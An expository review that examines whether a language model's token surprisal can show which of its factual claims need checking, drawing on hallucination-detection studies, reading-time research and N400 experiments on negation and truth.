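# Whether a language model's surprisal shows where its factual claims need checking

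## What surprisal is and what it is asked to do

Language models such as ChatGPT write long answers that mix true and false statements, and a person checking an answer usually has time to verify only a few of them. Some researchers propose choosing those few by surprisal, which measures how improbable each word was, given the words before it. They hope the model's own probabilities show where it is most likely to be wrong.

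Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, split 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into small units, such as a date, a name, the phrase "strategic thinking" or the word "he". A biography had about 120 units on average, and about 18 of them (15%) were hallucinations, meaning content that is false or lacks support in the source the model was working from. If a checker has time for twenty units, picking them at random would find about three hallucinations, while a perfect ranking would find all 18. Surprisal is worth following if it helps the checker find well over three.

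Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, make the proposal outright. Their system splits an answer into short single-fact claims, matches each claim to the words that express it, turns the probabilities of those words into one score per claim, and highlights for the user the claims whose score passes a threshold. It needs no encyclopedia or search engine, and that is the attraction, since looking everything up is slow and costly. (The score they end up recommending is a modified one, because raw probabilities turn out to pick up a good deal besides factual doubt.)

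### Probability, surprisal and entropy

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The surprisal of the token that actually appears is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(token) = −log P(token | preceding text)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a token that was certain to appear has 0. Papers often use natural logarithms instead, whose unit is about 1.44 bits. This changes the numbers but not the ranking. "Surprise" here means only low probability, as *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) states explicitly. It implies nothing about what a model feels.

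Surprisal goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which measured information with a logarithm and set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Hale's *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001) proposed surprisal as a measure of how hard each word of a sentence is for a reader. Levy's *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (2007) derived the same quantity from how much a reader must revise an interpretation at each new word.

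The entropy at a position in the text is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could appear there, weighted by probability: H = −Σ p log p. Unlike surprisal, it doesn't depend on which token appears. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n possible tokens are equally likely.

Take the sentence "The library opened in 1932", treat each word as one token, and invent some probabilities:

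| Token | Its probability | Where the rest of the probability lay | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/2 | "It" 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| library | 1/4 | three other nouns, 1/4 each | 2 | 2 |
| opened | 1/8 | "was" 1/2, "stands" 1/4, "closed" 1/8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| in | 1/2 | "on" 1/4, "to" 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1932 | 1/2 | 64 other years, 1/128 each | 1 | 4 |

The year has a surprisal of 1 bit, no more than the word "in". But the other half of the probability at that position is spread evenly over 64 different years, each of which would have had a surprisal of 7 bits, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + 64 × 1/128 × 7 = 4 bits. A checker who ranked tokens by surprisal would start with "opened", which scores high mainly because "was" would have been a more common continuation. A checker who ranked them by entropy would start with the year. Surprisal can also be high where entropy is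 low. If "was" had 99% of the probability and "opened" had the other 1%, a random draw that produced "opened" would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits at a position with an entropy of less than a tenth of a bit.

Claims have more than one token, and studies combine the token scores differently. The simplest baseline in Fadeeva and colleagues multiplies the probabilities, giving 1/256 for the library sentence. This is equivalent to adding the surprisals, which gives 8 bits, and it penalises long claims. Yeh and colleagues average over the tokens of a unit, which here would give 1.6 bits. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, take the highest token score in each name, date or similar span. Applied to this whole sentence, their rule would give 3 bits, and the year's surprisal would not affect the result. Perplexity, another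 common score, is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits, which here is 2 to the power 1.6, or about 3.

### Content, errors and consequences

A checker who follows high surprisal scores might be looking for a text's checkable content, its errors, or the places where an error would do harm, and these can differ. Suppose a letter about a patient mentions a love of gardening, an appointment in March and a daily dose of 50 milligrams, but the appointment is really in May and everything else is right. All three details can be checked, the month is the error, and the dose is where an error would matter most. A careful checker would verify the dose however confident the model was.

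Surprisal isn't designed to measure the last of these, the consequences for the patient. It is calculated from a token's probability, which depends on the preceding text and the model's training. The checker has to supply knowledge of the consequences.

A score that detects only content, such as names and numbers, can look as if it detects errors. In the biographies they study, Yeh and colleagues count neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct. A score that only separated names and numbers from these words would therefore pick out false units better than chance, even though it could not tell a false date from a true one. The harder test is whether surprisal separates false tokens from true ones of the same kind.

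To separate content from wording, we can call a token truth-relevant if replacing it with another plausible token would change whether the claim is true. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from a text about a price. If a model splits its probability between "699" and "499" after "$1,", the price is uncertain. If it splits between "an" and "the" after "$1,699 with", only the wording is uncertain. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) uses nearly the same idea for short answers. It defines "exact answer tokens" as tokens whose modification changes whether the answer is correct, although in practice its experimenters used a language model to identify them.

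Fadeeva and colleagues automate the substitution. They replace a word with each of the model's own likely alternatives, and a second model judges whether the new version implies the original, contradicts it, or does neither. If it implies the original, the two words are ways of saying the same thing ("painting" and "art" in their example). If it contradicts the original, the first model also gave some probability to a conflicting claim. If it does neither, the alternative would have begun a different claim, as when a sentence could continue with either a person's year of graduation or their field of study. Only contradictions lower the researchers' confidence in the claim.

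The substitution test identifies where a claim could change, but it does not establish which token is wrong. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" is false, and changing either the city or the person could make it true. The test also only partly matches the grammatical division between content words, which name things, properties or events, and function words such as "of" and "the". Replacing the function word "after" with "before" can reverse a claim about the order of two events, yet Fadeeva and colleagues' method treats every function word as certain.

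### Which model, and whose text

A program can compute surprisal on text the model is writing or on text from elsewhere that the model only reads. The formula is the same, but the values are distributed differently. When a model writes, each token is drawn from its own distribution, so tokens of very high surprisal are rare. If the program always takes the most probable token, surprisal at each position is the lowest possible and never exceeds the entropy there. Text from elsewhere can contain tokens the model would almost never choose. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, had models read sentences made from templates. In their example, "Brasília" as the capital of Malta has a surprisal of 18.1, against 0.16 for "Valletta". A model that gave "Brasília" such a low probability would almost never write that sentence itself. It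 gave a fair amount of probability to most of the false statements it does write, and its overseer, the person or system that checks its output, has to catch those. So I would not expect success on planted falsehoods to carry over automatically to the model's own.

Many studies fall between the two cases. Yeh and colleagues scored ChatGPT's biographies with 17 other models, so their surprisal values come from models that did not write the text. Fadeeva and colleagues object to this substitution because it creates a gap between the text and the uncertainty measured. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that different models give substantially different surprisal values, so the gap is real. Obeso and colleagues scored each model on its own answers, which is closer to an overseer's situation but requires access to the model's probabilities.

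Surprisal also depends on how the model was trained. A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant and can shift its probabilities without adding any knowledge of the facts. Suppose a base model gives "1932" a probability of 0.5 and the post-trained version gives it 0.95. The surprisal falls from 1 bit to 0.07 bits, though post-training has added no information about the library. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that answers given 80% are right 80% of the time. If such years are right half the time, the base model is well calibrated here and the assistant is not. A false year at 0.95 would be a confident error, meaning a false statement whose tokens the model gave high probability. Someone checking tokens from most to least surprising would reach it near the end.

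### How to grade a ranking

In the earlier biography, 18 of the 120 units are false. If a score flags 40 units and 12 of those are false, its precision, the share of flagged units that are false, is 12 out of 40, or 30%. Its recall, the share of false units that it flags, is 12 out of 18, or 67%. The other 28 flagged units are false alarms, correct units sent for checking, and they make up 27% of the 102 correct units.

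Any score can reach full recall if every unit is flagged, so researchers often fix the false-alarm rate and compare recall at that rate. A threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate flags about ten of the 102 correct units. If it also flags six of the 18 false units, recall is 33%.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two false items have surprisals of 3 and 5 bits and three true items have surprisals of 1, 2 and 4 bits, the false item has the higher surprisal in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

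AUROC scores the whole ranking, so it can mislead a checker who will see only the top. Dentan and colleagues report a similar case using other measures. Their method did slightly worse overall than that of Fadeeva and colleagues, but over the part of the ranking that covers the first fifth of the errors, its average precision was 78%, against 69%. Researchers use the same measures to compare surprisal with alternatives such as semantic entropy (the spread of meanings across several sampled answers to the same question) and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations).

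### The five premises

For surprisal to tell an overseer which factual claims to check first, five things have to hold:

1. The truth of a claim depends on words that one can identify.
2. Those words are the surprising ones.
3. Among them, false words are more surprising than true ones.
4. This remains so after post-training.
5. A checker who acts on surprisal catches more, for the same effort, than one who does not.

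The following sections test these premises, which can fail separately. Obeso and colleagues point to a problem with the first, which is that many factual errors assert a false relation between real people, places or dates, leaving no single invented name to find. If the second premise holds and the third fails, surprisal shows where the factual claims are but not which of them are wrong. That might still save time, but only for a checker who would not have checked the names and numbers anyway.

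## Whether the words that carry a claim are the surprising ones

A birth year is the easy case for the substitution test. In "Marie Curie was born in 1867", almost any other year makes the sentence false, and most of the model's likely alternatives at that point are also years. The claim therefore depends on an identifiable token, or on the two or three tokens into which the model splits the number.

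A surname after a first name is a harder case. In "Elvis Presley recorded the song in 1956", replacing "Presley" with "Costello" names a different singer and makes the claim false, so the surname is truth-relevant. But if a model gives "Presley" a probability of 99% after "Elvis", the surname's surprisal is only about 0.01 bits, whatever the rest of the sentence claims. The test for truth-relevance also requires another *plausible* token without specifying who judges plausibility. If the model supplies the substitutes, as it does for Fadeeva and colleagues, a token with a probability near 100% has none and drops out of the truth-relevant set, which makes the second premise partly true by definition. To test the premise fairly, someone other than the model should judge only whether another surname would make sense there.

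A wrong unit of measurement may not be surprising if it comes before the name of the thing measured. Doctors prescribe levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in micrograms, so "The patient takes 50 milligrams of levothyroxine" overstates the dose a thousandfold. The wrong token is "milligrams", but the model writes it before the drug is named, when it is an ordinary word to follow "50". Any surprise comes at "levothyroxine", which is correct.

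Errors involving "not" are often omissions. "The mushroom is safe to eat" may be false because "not" is missing, and a missing word has no surprisal. The omission can show up in the surprisal of the next word. If the model gave "not" a probability of 30% after "is", then "safe" had a probability of at most 70%, and so a surprisal of at least 0.5 bits. But "safe" would have the same surprisal if the 30% had gone to "perfectly", so its surprisal doesn't show that "not" is the missing word.

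"Only" and "most" raise a different problem, because dropping or replacing them can change a claim without making it false. If a museum opens only on Sundays, dropping "only" leaves a weaker sentence that is still true. If 60% of members voted for a plan, "most members" is right, "some members" is also true, and "all members" is false. The entailment rule of Fadeeva and colleagues would wrongly class "all" as another way of saying "most" here, because "all members voted for it" implies that most did.

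### Errors with no wrong word

"Plato taught Socrates" reverses the true relation but uses the same words as the true sentence. A model computes surprisal from left to right, so if the falsehood causes any surprise, most of it will probably fall on the last word, "Socrates". If the same claim is phrased as "Socrates was a pupil of Plato", the surprise will probably fall on "Plato" instead. High surprisal marks the point at which a sentence became unlikely, and for a false relation that point depends on the phrasing. The surprise may also be slight, because the two names often appear together.

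*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) describes a way to isolate the relation, which is to measure a verb's surprisal after a plausible and an implausible version of the same context and take the difference. Subtracting removes the effect of how rare or common the verb is in itself. An overseer has only the one sentence the model wrote, so they can't tell how much of a verb's surprisal comes from the relation. A plausible claim can also be false. For example, "Plato taught Socrates" is plausible to anyone who doesn't know which man was older.

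Other errors begin at a word that is not itself false. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for "forking tokens", single tokens whose replacement by a likely alternative makes the rest of the text turn out differently. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question. At each token of the answer, they substituted each sufficiently probable alternative and had the model finish the text many times. They then used a statistical test to look for positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

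Some of the forks are where one would expect. In the paper's illustration, a model asked for the British head of state first writes the current year. It then answers Queen Elizabeth if it wrote 2021, or King Charles if it wrote 2024. The year clearly affects whether the answer is true. But once "2021" is in the text, the wrong monarch follows with near certainty, so the false answer has almost no surprisal. In a real case from a set of trivia questions, the most likely answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token of the reasoning, when it switched in a single step to Mia Sara, which was wrong.

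Bigelow and colleagues also found forks at punctuation marks, at spaces, and at the choice between "that" and "who". Swapping "who" for "that" changes no fact itself and matters only because the model writes different words afterwards. The substitution test therefore misses these forks if it keeps the rest of the sentence fixed.

Three worked examples in *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) are a bigger problem for the second premise. A small assistant model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, solved school arithmetic problems by always taking the most probable token. In each problem, at one point that token was a comma, a full stop or the word "The", and the solution that followed left out a quantity it needed, such as the host of a birthday party, who should have been counted as a guest. The better continuation began with a rarer word ("invited", "one", "Each") that the model ranked second or third.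 When the experimenters weakened the model's general bias toward frequent tokens, it took the rarer word and got the answer right. At all three points, the token that led to the error had the lowest surprisal of any candidate. The paper presents these as illustrations, and three cases can't show how common the pattern is.

### Where a model's signals of truth lie

Experiments on models' internal activations support the first premise. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations at different positions in an answer. The probes told correct answers from wrong ones best at the exact answer tokens, such as "Columbia" in a long reply about the capital of South Carolina. So for short factual questions, the truth of an answer can be traced to particular words. Because the probes used activations, the result doesn't show whether those words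 are surprising. Orgad and colleagues also found cases in which a model encoded the correct answer internally but consistently wrote a wrong one. In those cases, the output probabilities would mislead a checker even at the right token.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, using 12 models and four sets of questions to find where the signal at the answer tokens comes from. A model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention, and they blocked attention to the key words of the question ("capital" and "South Carolina"). The probe's prediction flipped for some answers but hardly changed for others. For this second group, it also stayed much the same when the model read only the answer, without the question.

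The answers whose signal depended on the question tended to involve well-known people and places, and the models got more of them right. The self-contained signal was more common with obscure subjects. This fits the problem with "Plato taught Socrates". When a model has the relevant knowledge, a probe at "Columbia" mostly detects whether the answer matches the question. The answer token is still the place to look, but whether it is correct depends on how it relates to other words in the text.

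Knowing exactly which tokens carry the answer helped only slightly in a test reported in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The test used five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It measured certainty, meaning how far the model's prediction at each position favours its top choices over the rest, which is closer to low entropy than to low surprisal. When certainty was averaged over the whole response, it distinguished correct from incorrect responses to the same competition mathematics or advanced science question with an AUROC of 0.615. Averaging over the final answer alone raised this to 0.633. Bigelow and colleagues' account would explain the small gain, because by the time a model states its answer, the working has mostly settled what the answer will be.

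### Surprisal by kind of word

Word frequency alone gives a reason to expect content words to be more surprising than function words. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) counts both across many languages and finds in all of them that function words are few but make up a disproportionately large share of running text, while content words, which in this study include numerals, are many and individually less frequent. Before taking context into account, a model will therefore tend to assign a lower probability, and so a higher surprisal, to one of thousands of nouns than to one of a few dozen prepositions.

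Context narrows the gap in surprisal between content words and function words. *Larger-Context Language Modelling* (2015), which predates the present kind of language model, measured perplexity separately for each part of speech on film reviews, news articles and a standard newspaper corpus. When the model could see more of the preceding sentences, the words that became more predictable were the nouns, adjectives and verbs. Knowing a document's topic helps much more in predicting its nouns than in predicting where a function word such as "of" will appear.

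Recent measurements on text that models write themselves are coarser. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by the characters in them. All five models predicted word-like tokens with less certainty, on average, than punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits. This only partly supports the second premise, since numbers are among the easiest things in a text to get wrong. But digits in a mathematical argument are often copied from the line above or follow from a calculation, so the result may not apply to dates in a biography. The word-like category also includes both "of" and "polonium", so the measurements don't compare function words with content words. Within words, the models predicted the first piece with less certainty than the later ones, presumably because the first piece selects the word and the rest complete its spelling.

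Even if content words have higher surprisal on average, they may contribute less than half of a passage's total. In a 100-token passage, for example, 20 tokens might carry the claims, with 3 bits of surprisal each, while the other 80 have 1 bit each. The claim-carrying tokens would then contribute 60 bits and the rest 80. A checker that adds up surprisal over such a passage would mostly be measuring wording.

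Two studies of model-written answers report a mismatch between how uncertain the model is about a word and how much the word adds to the meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023) scores each token's relevance by deleting it and having a second model judge how much the meaning of the text changes, then compares this score with the token's share of the total uncertainty. Tokens that add little meaning made up a considerable proportion of the text, and the usual formulas weight them the same as the rest. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024) applied the same idea to medical answers by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (2023) and found that irrelevant words were the main source of uncertainty. Relevance to meaning isn't quite the same as relevance to truth, because deleting a birth year leaves a vaguer sentence that is still true. But the findings count against treating a whole answer's surprisal as doubt about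 its facts.

### Reading times

Surprisal has been tested longest as a theory of human reading, and people do spend longer on words to which a language model assigns low probability. Researchers usually predict the time spent on each word from simple properties such as its length, then measure how much adding surprisal improves the prediction. For years, surprisal from better language models gave better predictions, which suggested that the words with high surprisal were also the ones readers found informative.

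Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that this had reversed. They tested 17 models from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading data. In the Natural Stories Corpus, 181 people read ten stories, pressing a key to bring up each word. In the Dundee Corpus, an eye-tracker recorded ten people reading 67 newspaper editorials. Within each family, the larger the model, the worse it predicted reading times.

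They then looked for the words responsible, and proper names stood out in both corpora and all three model families. People spent longer on names than the larger models' surprisal predicted, perhaps because readers recall what they know about the person or thing named. A model can easily predict the rest of a name once it has seen the first tokens, and "Presley" is almost certain after "Elvis". Reading times for other nouns and for adjectives also tended to exceed the predictions. For all these groups of words, average surprisal typically fell by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models of a family, so the larger model gave the words over four times the probability. For modal verbs such as "could", it fell by less than 1 bit.

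Oh and Schuler also report that the larger models overpredict reading times on modals and conjunctions. This is mostly an effect of converting surprisal to reading time. In an invented example, a small model gives a name 10 bits and a modal 4, and the best conversion is 3 milliseconds per bit, so the predictions are 30 and 12 milliseconds. A larger model gives the name 5 bits and the modal 3.5. Because its scores are lower overall, the regression fits a steeper conversion, say 5 milliseconds per bit, and the predictions become 25 and 17.5 milliseconds. The modal's predicted time rises even though its surprisal falls. A checker uses surprisal directly, and on that measure names and nouns are closer to modals and conjunctions in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

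Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer an explanation based on how people read. An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. A unigram model uses only the word's own frequency, and a bigram model uses the word before it. In eye-tracking data from 470 people reading short passages, unigram and bigram surprisal generally matched reading times more closely than surprisal based on longer sequences did. Michaelov and Levy then tested three families of neural models at different stages of training, using additional data from people reading a whole novel. The closer a model's surprisal was to bigram surprisal, the better it matched the time readers spent on a word before first moving on, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99. They point out that readers' eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a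 second, too soon for them to have interpreted it in light of the whole preceding sentence.

If they are right, reading times only weakly support using surprisal to check facts. A bigram model gives "Plato" the same surprisal after "of" whoever is named as his pupil, so it can't detect when that relation is false. Reading times would confirm only that surprisal measures how familiar a word is after the words just before it.

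Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this reversal in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*. They computed surprisal from the intermediate layers of large models, as if each model had stopped partway through its calculation. These early predictions matched reading data as well as small models' predictions did, or better. Large models therefore still contain reader-like expectations, but the probabilities an overseer normally gets come from the last layer.

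Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models of increasing size on the same text and tested them on three sets of Chinese reading data. Surprisal helped to predict reading times in all three, contrary to two earlier studies. The largest model did best on a detective novel and worst on encyclopedia-style passages, while a middle-sized model was best at predicting total reading time on news reports. Their largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters, well below most of the range in which Oh and Schuler saw the decline, but the results suggest that larger models are not always worse at predicting reading times.

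### Better models and familiar names

The dispute is about how well surprisal predicts people's reading times. The drop in surprisal on names and nouns was measured separately, from the models alone, and is the part that matters to an overseer. Oh and Schuler's models are old and were trained only to predict text, but their explanation, that larger models memorize more of the word sequences in their training data, should apply at least as strongly to the much more capable models of 2026. True and well-known names will tend to become unsurprising, so surprisal will be a poorer guide to where a text's factual content is.

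Surprisal could become a better guide to error at the same time. If the surprisal of correct names falls from 6 bits to 2 while that of wrong names stays at 6, the wrong ones stand out, and a checker no longer wastes time on every name. This only works if wrong names stay surprising, as an invented co-author or an obscure town picked from many candidates may well do.

A famous name in the wrong place, however, may have low surprisal. An example is "The first singer to record 'Hound Dog' was Elvis Presley". Big Mama Thornton recorded it first, in 1952, but Presley's version is far better known, and a model trained on many texts that mention him with the song may give "Elvis" a high probability. Suppose "Elvis" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "Presley" has 0.01. Averaging over the name, as Yeh and colleagues do, gives about half a bit, and taking the maximum, as Obeso and colleagues do, gives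 1. Either score would put the false name near the bottom of the list, and the correct name might have ranked higher.

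## Whether readers' brains respond to falsehood or to the unexpected

Psychologists have studied the problem in the Elvis example with human readers, who don't always find false words unexpected or true words expected. Much of their evidence comes from the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Electrodes on the scalp record it as a dip in voltage (the N stands for "negative") that is larger when the word is less expected.

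*Strong Prediction* (Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in which the N400 first appeared. People read sentences such as "He takes his coffee with cream and sugar", but in some the last word was replaced with one that made no sense, such as "dog". The nonsensical endings produced a larger response. Later work showed that sensible words also produce an N400, and that its size varies by degrees. Researchers measure how expected a word is by its cloze probability, the share of people who choose that word to fill a gap in a sentence. Some studies have found a correlation of −0.9 or stronger between cloze probability and the size of the N400.

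The N400 also resembles surprisal in that neither depends on whether the context strongly suggests a different word. Most readers expect "month" instead of "hour" in "The bill was due at the end of the hour", while no single ending stands out in "He kicked himself when he realized that he forgot the key". Michaelov and colleagues report that unlikely endings produce an N400 of similar size in both kinds of sentence. Entropy, however, does depend on this difference.

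### Yellow trains and white trains

Early results suggested that the N400 responds to truth as well. Haase, Spychalska and Werning (2019), in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, review a 2004 experiment in which people read that Dutch trains are yellow, white or sour. The trains are yellow, so "white" makes the sentence false and "sour" makes it nonsense. "White" produced a larger N400 than "yellow", and "sour" produced the largest. The responses to falsehood and to nonsense began at about the same time, which suggests that readers compared each word with the facts while still working out what the sentence meant.

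But "yellow" is also the word people who know Dutch trains would expect. In *From literal meaning to veracity in two hundred milliseconds*, Martin, Garcia and colleagues (2014) point out that the true words in the 2004 experiment had an average cloze probability of 49%. Some of the sentences allowed only one sensible completion, such as "The fall of the Berlin Wall reunited Germany". Naming any other country there would be both false and unexpected.

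Martin and colleagues therefore wrote sentences with no obvious completion. Their 18 readers saw, for example, "In a jewellery store one can buy bracelets and rings", with "croissants" replacing "bracelets" in the false version and "brains" in the nonsensical one. The true words had an average cloze probability of only 9%. False words still produced a larger N400 than true ones, and nonsensical words produced the largest. Unlike in the earlier result, the response to nonsense began about 200 milliseconds before the response to falsehood.

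This doesn't fully separate truth from expectation, because the false words were even less expected than the true ones. In the analyzed trials, the average cloze probability was 8.0% for true words and 0.7% for false ones. Treating these averages as probabilities makes the true words nearly 12 times as likely, a difference of about 3.6 bits of surprisal.

After the readings, each reader marked every true or false sentence as true, false or "don't know". The experimenters sorted the sentences by these answers instead of the official facts, so the false condition contained only sentences that the reader believed to be false. The "don't know" sentences, slightly more than half of them false, produced an N400 that did not differ reliably from the response to either true sentences or nonsense. With about 11 such trials per reader, this result leaves open how people respond to false statements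 they can't recognise as false. Those cases are the most similar to the ones that worry a model's overseer, in which the model lacks the fact.

### True sentences with "not"

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth but leaves the other words as they were. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) used this in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*. They showed people simple statements piece by piece and had them indicate whether each was true or false. Haase and colleagues illustrate the result with sentences about a bee:

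| Sentence | Truth | N400 to the last word |
|---|---|---|
| A bee is an insect | True | Smaller |
| A bee is a truck | False | Larger |
| A bee is not an insect | False | Smaller |
| A bee is not a truck | True | Larger |

"Truck" produced the larger N400 in both pairs. If the N400 responded to falsehood, "insect" would have produced the larger one in the negated pair. Fischler and colleagues concluded that the response reflects a mismatch between the two nouns, before the reader has worked out whether the sentence is true. On their account, a reader first understands "A bee is a truck" and then applies the "not".

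Later experiments reviewed by Haase and colleagues found the same reversal. One kept the last word the same and changed the first, so readers saw "Zebras are not stripy", which is false, and "Ladybirds are not stripy", which is true. The true sentence produced the larger N400. It still did when the negation came at the start ("It is not true that ladybirds are stripy"), which gave readers more time to take it into account.

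Another experiment had one group of readers judge whether sentences were true, while a second group only had to recognise sentences they had just read. Both groups showed the reversal. The group judging truth also showed a second, later response to false sentences. It came between 500 and 800 milliseconds after the last word in affirmative sentences, and between 800 and 1,000 milliseconds in negated ones. Readers' brains therefore do seem to register falsehood under negation, but after the N400 and perhaps only when the task calls for it. (The "perhaps" is needed because the second group's lack of a late response is a null result.)

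### When the negation is worth saying

"A bee is not a truck" is also a strange thing to say. People usually deny something that someone might have believed, as in "A whale is not a fish". Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that this strangeness had produced the earlier results. They wrote sets of four sentences, two with negation and two without. Each pair differed in one word, which made the sentence true or false. Thirty students rated how true and how natural each sentence was. The researchers then selected 120 sets in which the true negated sentence sounded natural and 120 in which it did not.

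"With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" belongs to the natural group because people think of diving as dangerous, while "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" belongs to the unnatural group. On a scale from 1 to 5, true negated sentences scored 3.9 for naturalness in the natural group and 1.9 in the unnatural group. Their truth ratings were nearly the same, at 4.5 and 4.8.

The recordings come from 24 other students, who read for meaning and did not have to judge truth. In the natural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true words, and negation did not change the effect. In the unnatural sentences, false words produced a larger N400 only when there was no negation. After "Bulletproof vests aren't very", the true word "dangerous" produced about as large a response as the false word "safe". Yet the raters easily told such sentences apart, rating the true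 ones 4.8 and the false ones 1.3.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg conclude that readers can take "not" into account immediately, contrary to the two-stage theory. Their explanation of the vest sentence is close to one based on expectation. After "Bulletproof vests aren't very", people would normally hear something both true and informative, such as "comfortable" or "cheap". "Dangerous" is true but uninformative, so they have little reason to expect it. In the diving sentence, the mention of equipment has already brought up safety, so the true word is also likely.

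*The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (Rück, Dudschig and colleagues, 2021) summarises a follow-up by Nieuwland that took the words' cloze probability into account. Truth had the same effect in affirmative and negative sentences when readers could predict the word, and the reversal appeared only when the word was hard to predict.

### Actors and singers

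The reversal might depend on pairing things as different as bees and trucks. Haase and colleagues tested this with closely matched professions. Their German sentences paired each of 80 well-known people with the person's real profession or a related one, as in "George Clooney is not a singer in the USA". The 31 readers only had to say whether a particular word had appeared in the sentence.

In the affirmative sentences, the false profession produced a reliably larger N400 than the true one, by about 0.7 microvolts over the right rear of the scalp. In the negated sentences, the *true* profession produced the larger response, by about 0.4 microvolts, but this difference was not statistically reliable (p = 0.17). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that negation fully reverses the effect for closely matched words.

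Haase and colleagues suggest that negation weakens the effect partly because a negated sentence has far more true endings. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader gives "actor" a probability of 1/2 after "George Clooney is currently". After "George Clooney is not", the reader might give 3/4 of the probability to true professions, spread evenly over 48 of them, and 1/16 to "actor", which the name brings to mind. The reader then strongly expects a true sentence. But because the 3/4 is divided among so many words, each true profession has a probability of only 1/64 and a surprisal of 6 bits, so the false "actor", at 4 bits, is less surprising than any of them.

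Predictability may not fully explain the effects of negation. Rück and colleagues showed people pairs of shapes, such as a white square and a black circle, with sentences like "The circle is not white". People have no lifelong association between circles and white, and some displays made the last word easy to predict. People judged true affirmative sentences faster than false ones, but they judged true negated sentences no faster than false ones, even when the last word was predictable. The study measured response times, which include the time taken to decide and press a button, so we can't tell from them how the N400 would have varied.

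Rück and colleagues also warn of circular reasoning in this research. Some experimenters assume that readers process "not" immediately and test whether the N400 reflects it, while others assume that the N400 would reflect it and test whether readers process "not" immediately. If truth has no effect on the N400 in an experiment, either assumption could be wrong.

### How much of the N400 surprisal explains

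Michaelov and colleagues tested directly whether a language model's surprisal can account for the N400. They gave each of 125 unfinished sentences four endings. For example, "It's hard to admit when one is" could end with "wrong", the word people most often supply; "incorrect", which is rarer but related in meaning; "lonely", which is equally rare and unrelated; or "screened", which makes little sense. Fifty people read the sentences while electrodes recorded their brain responses. The researchers then computed the surprisal of each last word with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI.

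Surprisal predicted the size of the N400 better than any other single measure tested. On a statistic that measures how much a predictor improves the fit, it scored 126.6. People's ratings of each sentence's plausibility scored 114.5, cloze probability scored 31.6, and two measures of how close the last word was in meaning to the earlier ones scored 49.1 and 30.6. Cloze probability is at a disadvantage here because only about 35 people filled each gap. A word that one of them supplied scores about 3%, and rarer words tend to score zero, whether they are merely unusual or absurd.

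Once surprisal was in the statistical model, neither plausibility ratings (1.9 on the same statistic) nor similarity (0.4) added anything reliable. Surprisal and the plausibility ratings were closely correlated (0.85). The seemingly separate effects of plausibility, similarity and expectation could all be effects of predictability.

The experiment did not vary truth. "On his vacation, he got some much needed sun" is no more false than the same sentence ending in "rest", yet the unrelated endings produced a larger N400 and had higher surprisal. The correlation with plausibility suggests that GPT-3's surprisal would be higher for claims that make little sense, but many of the false claims that need checking make sense.

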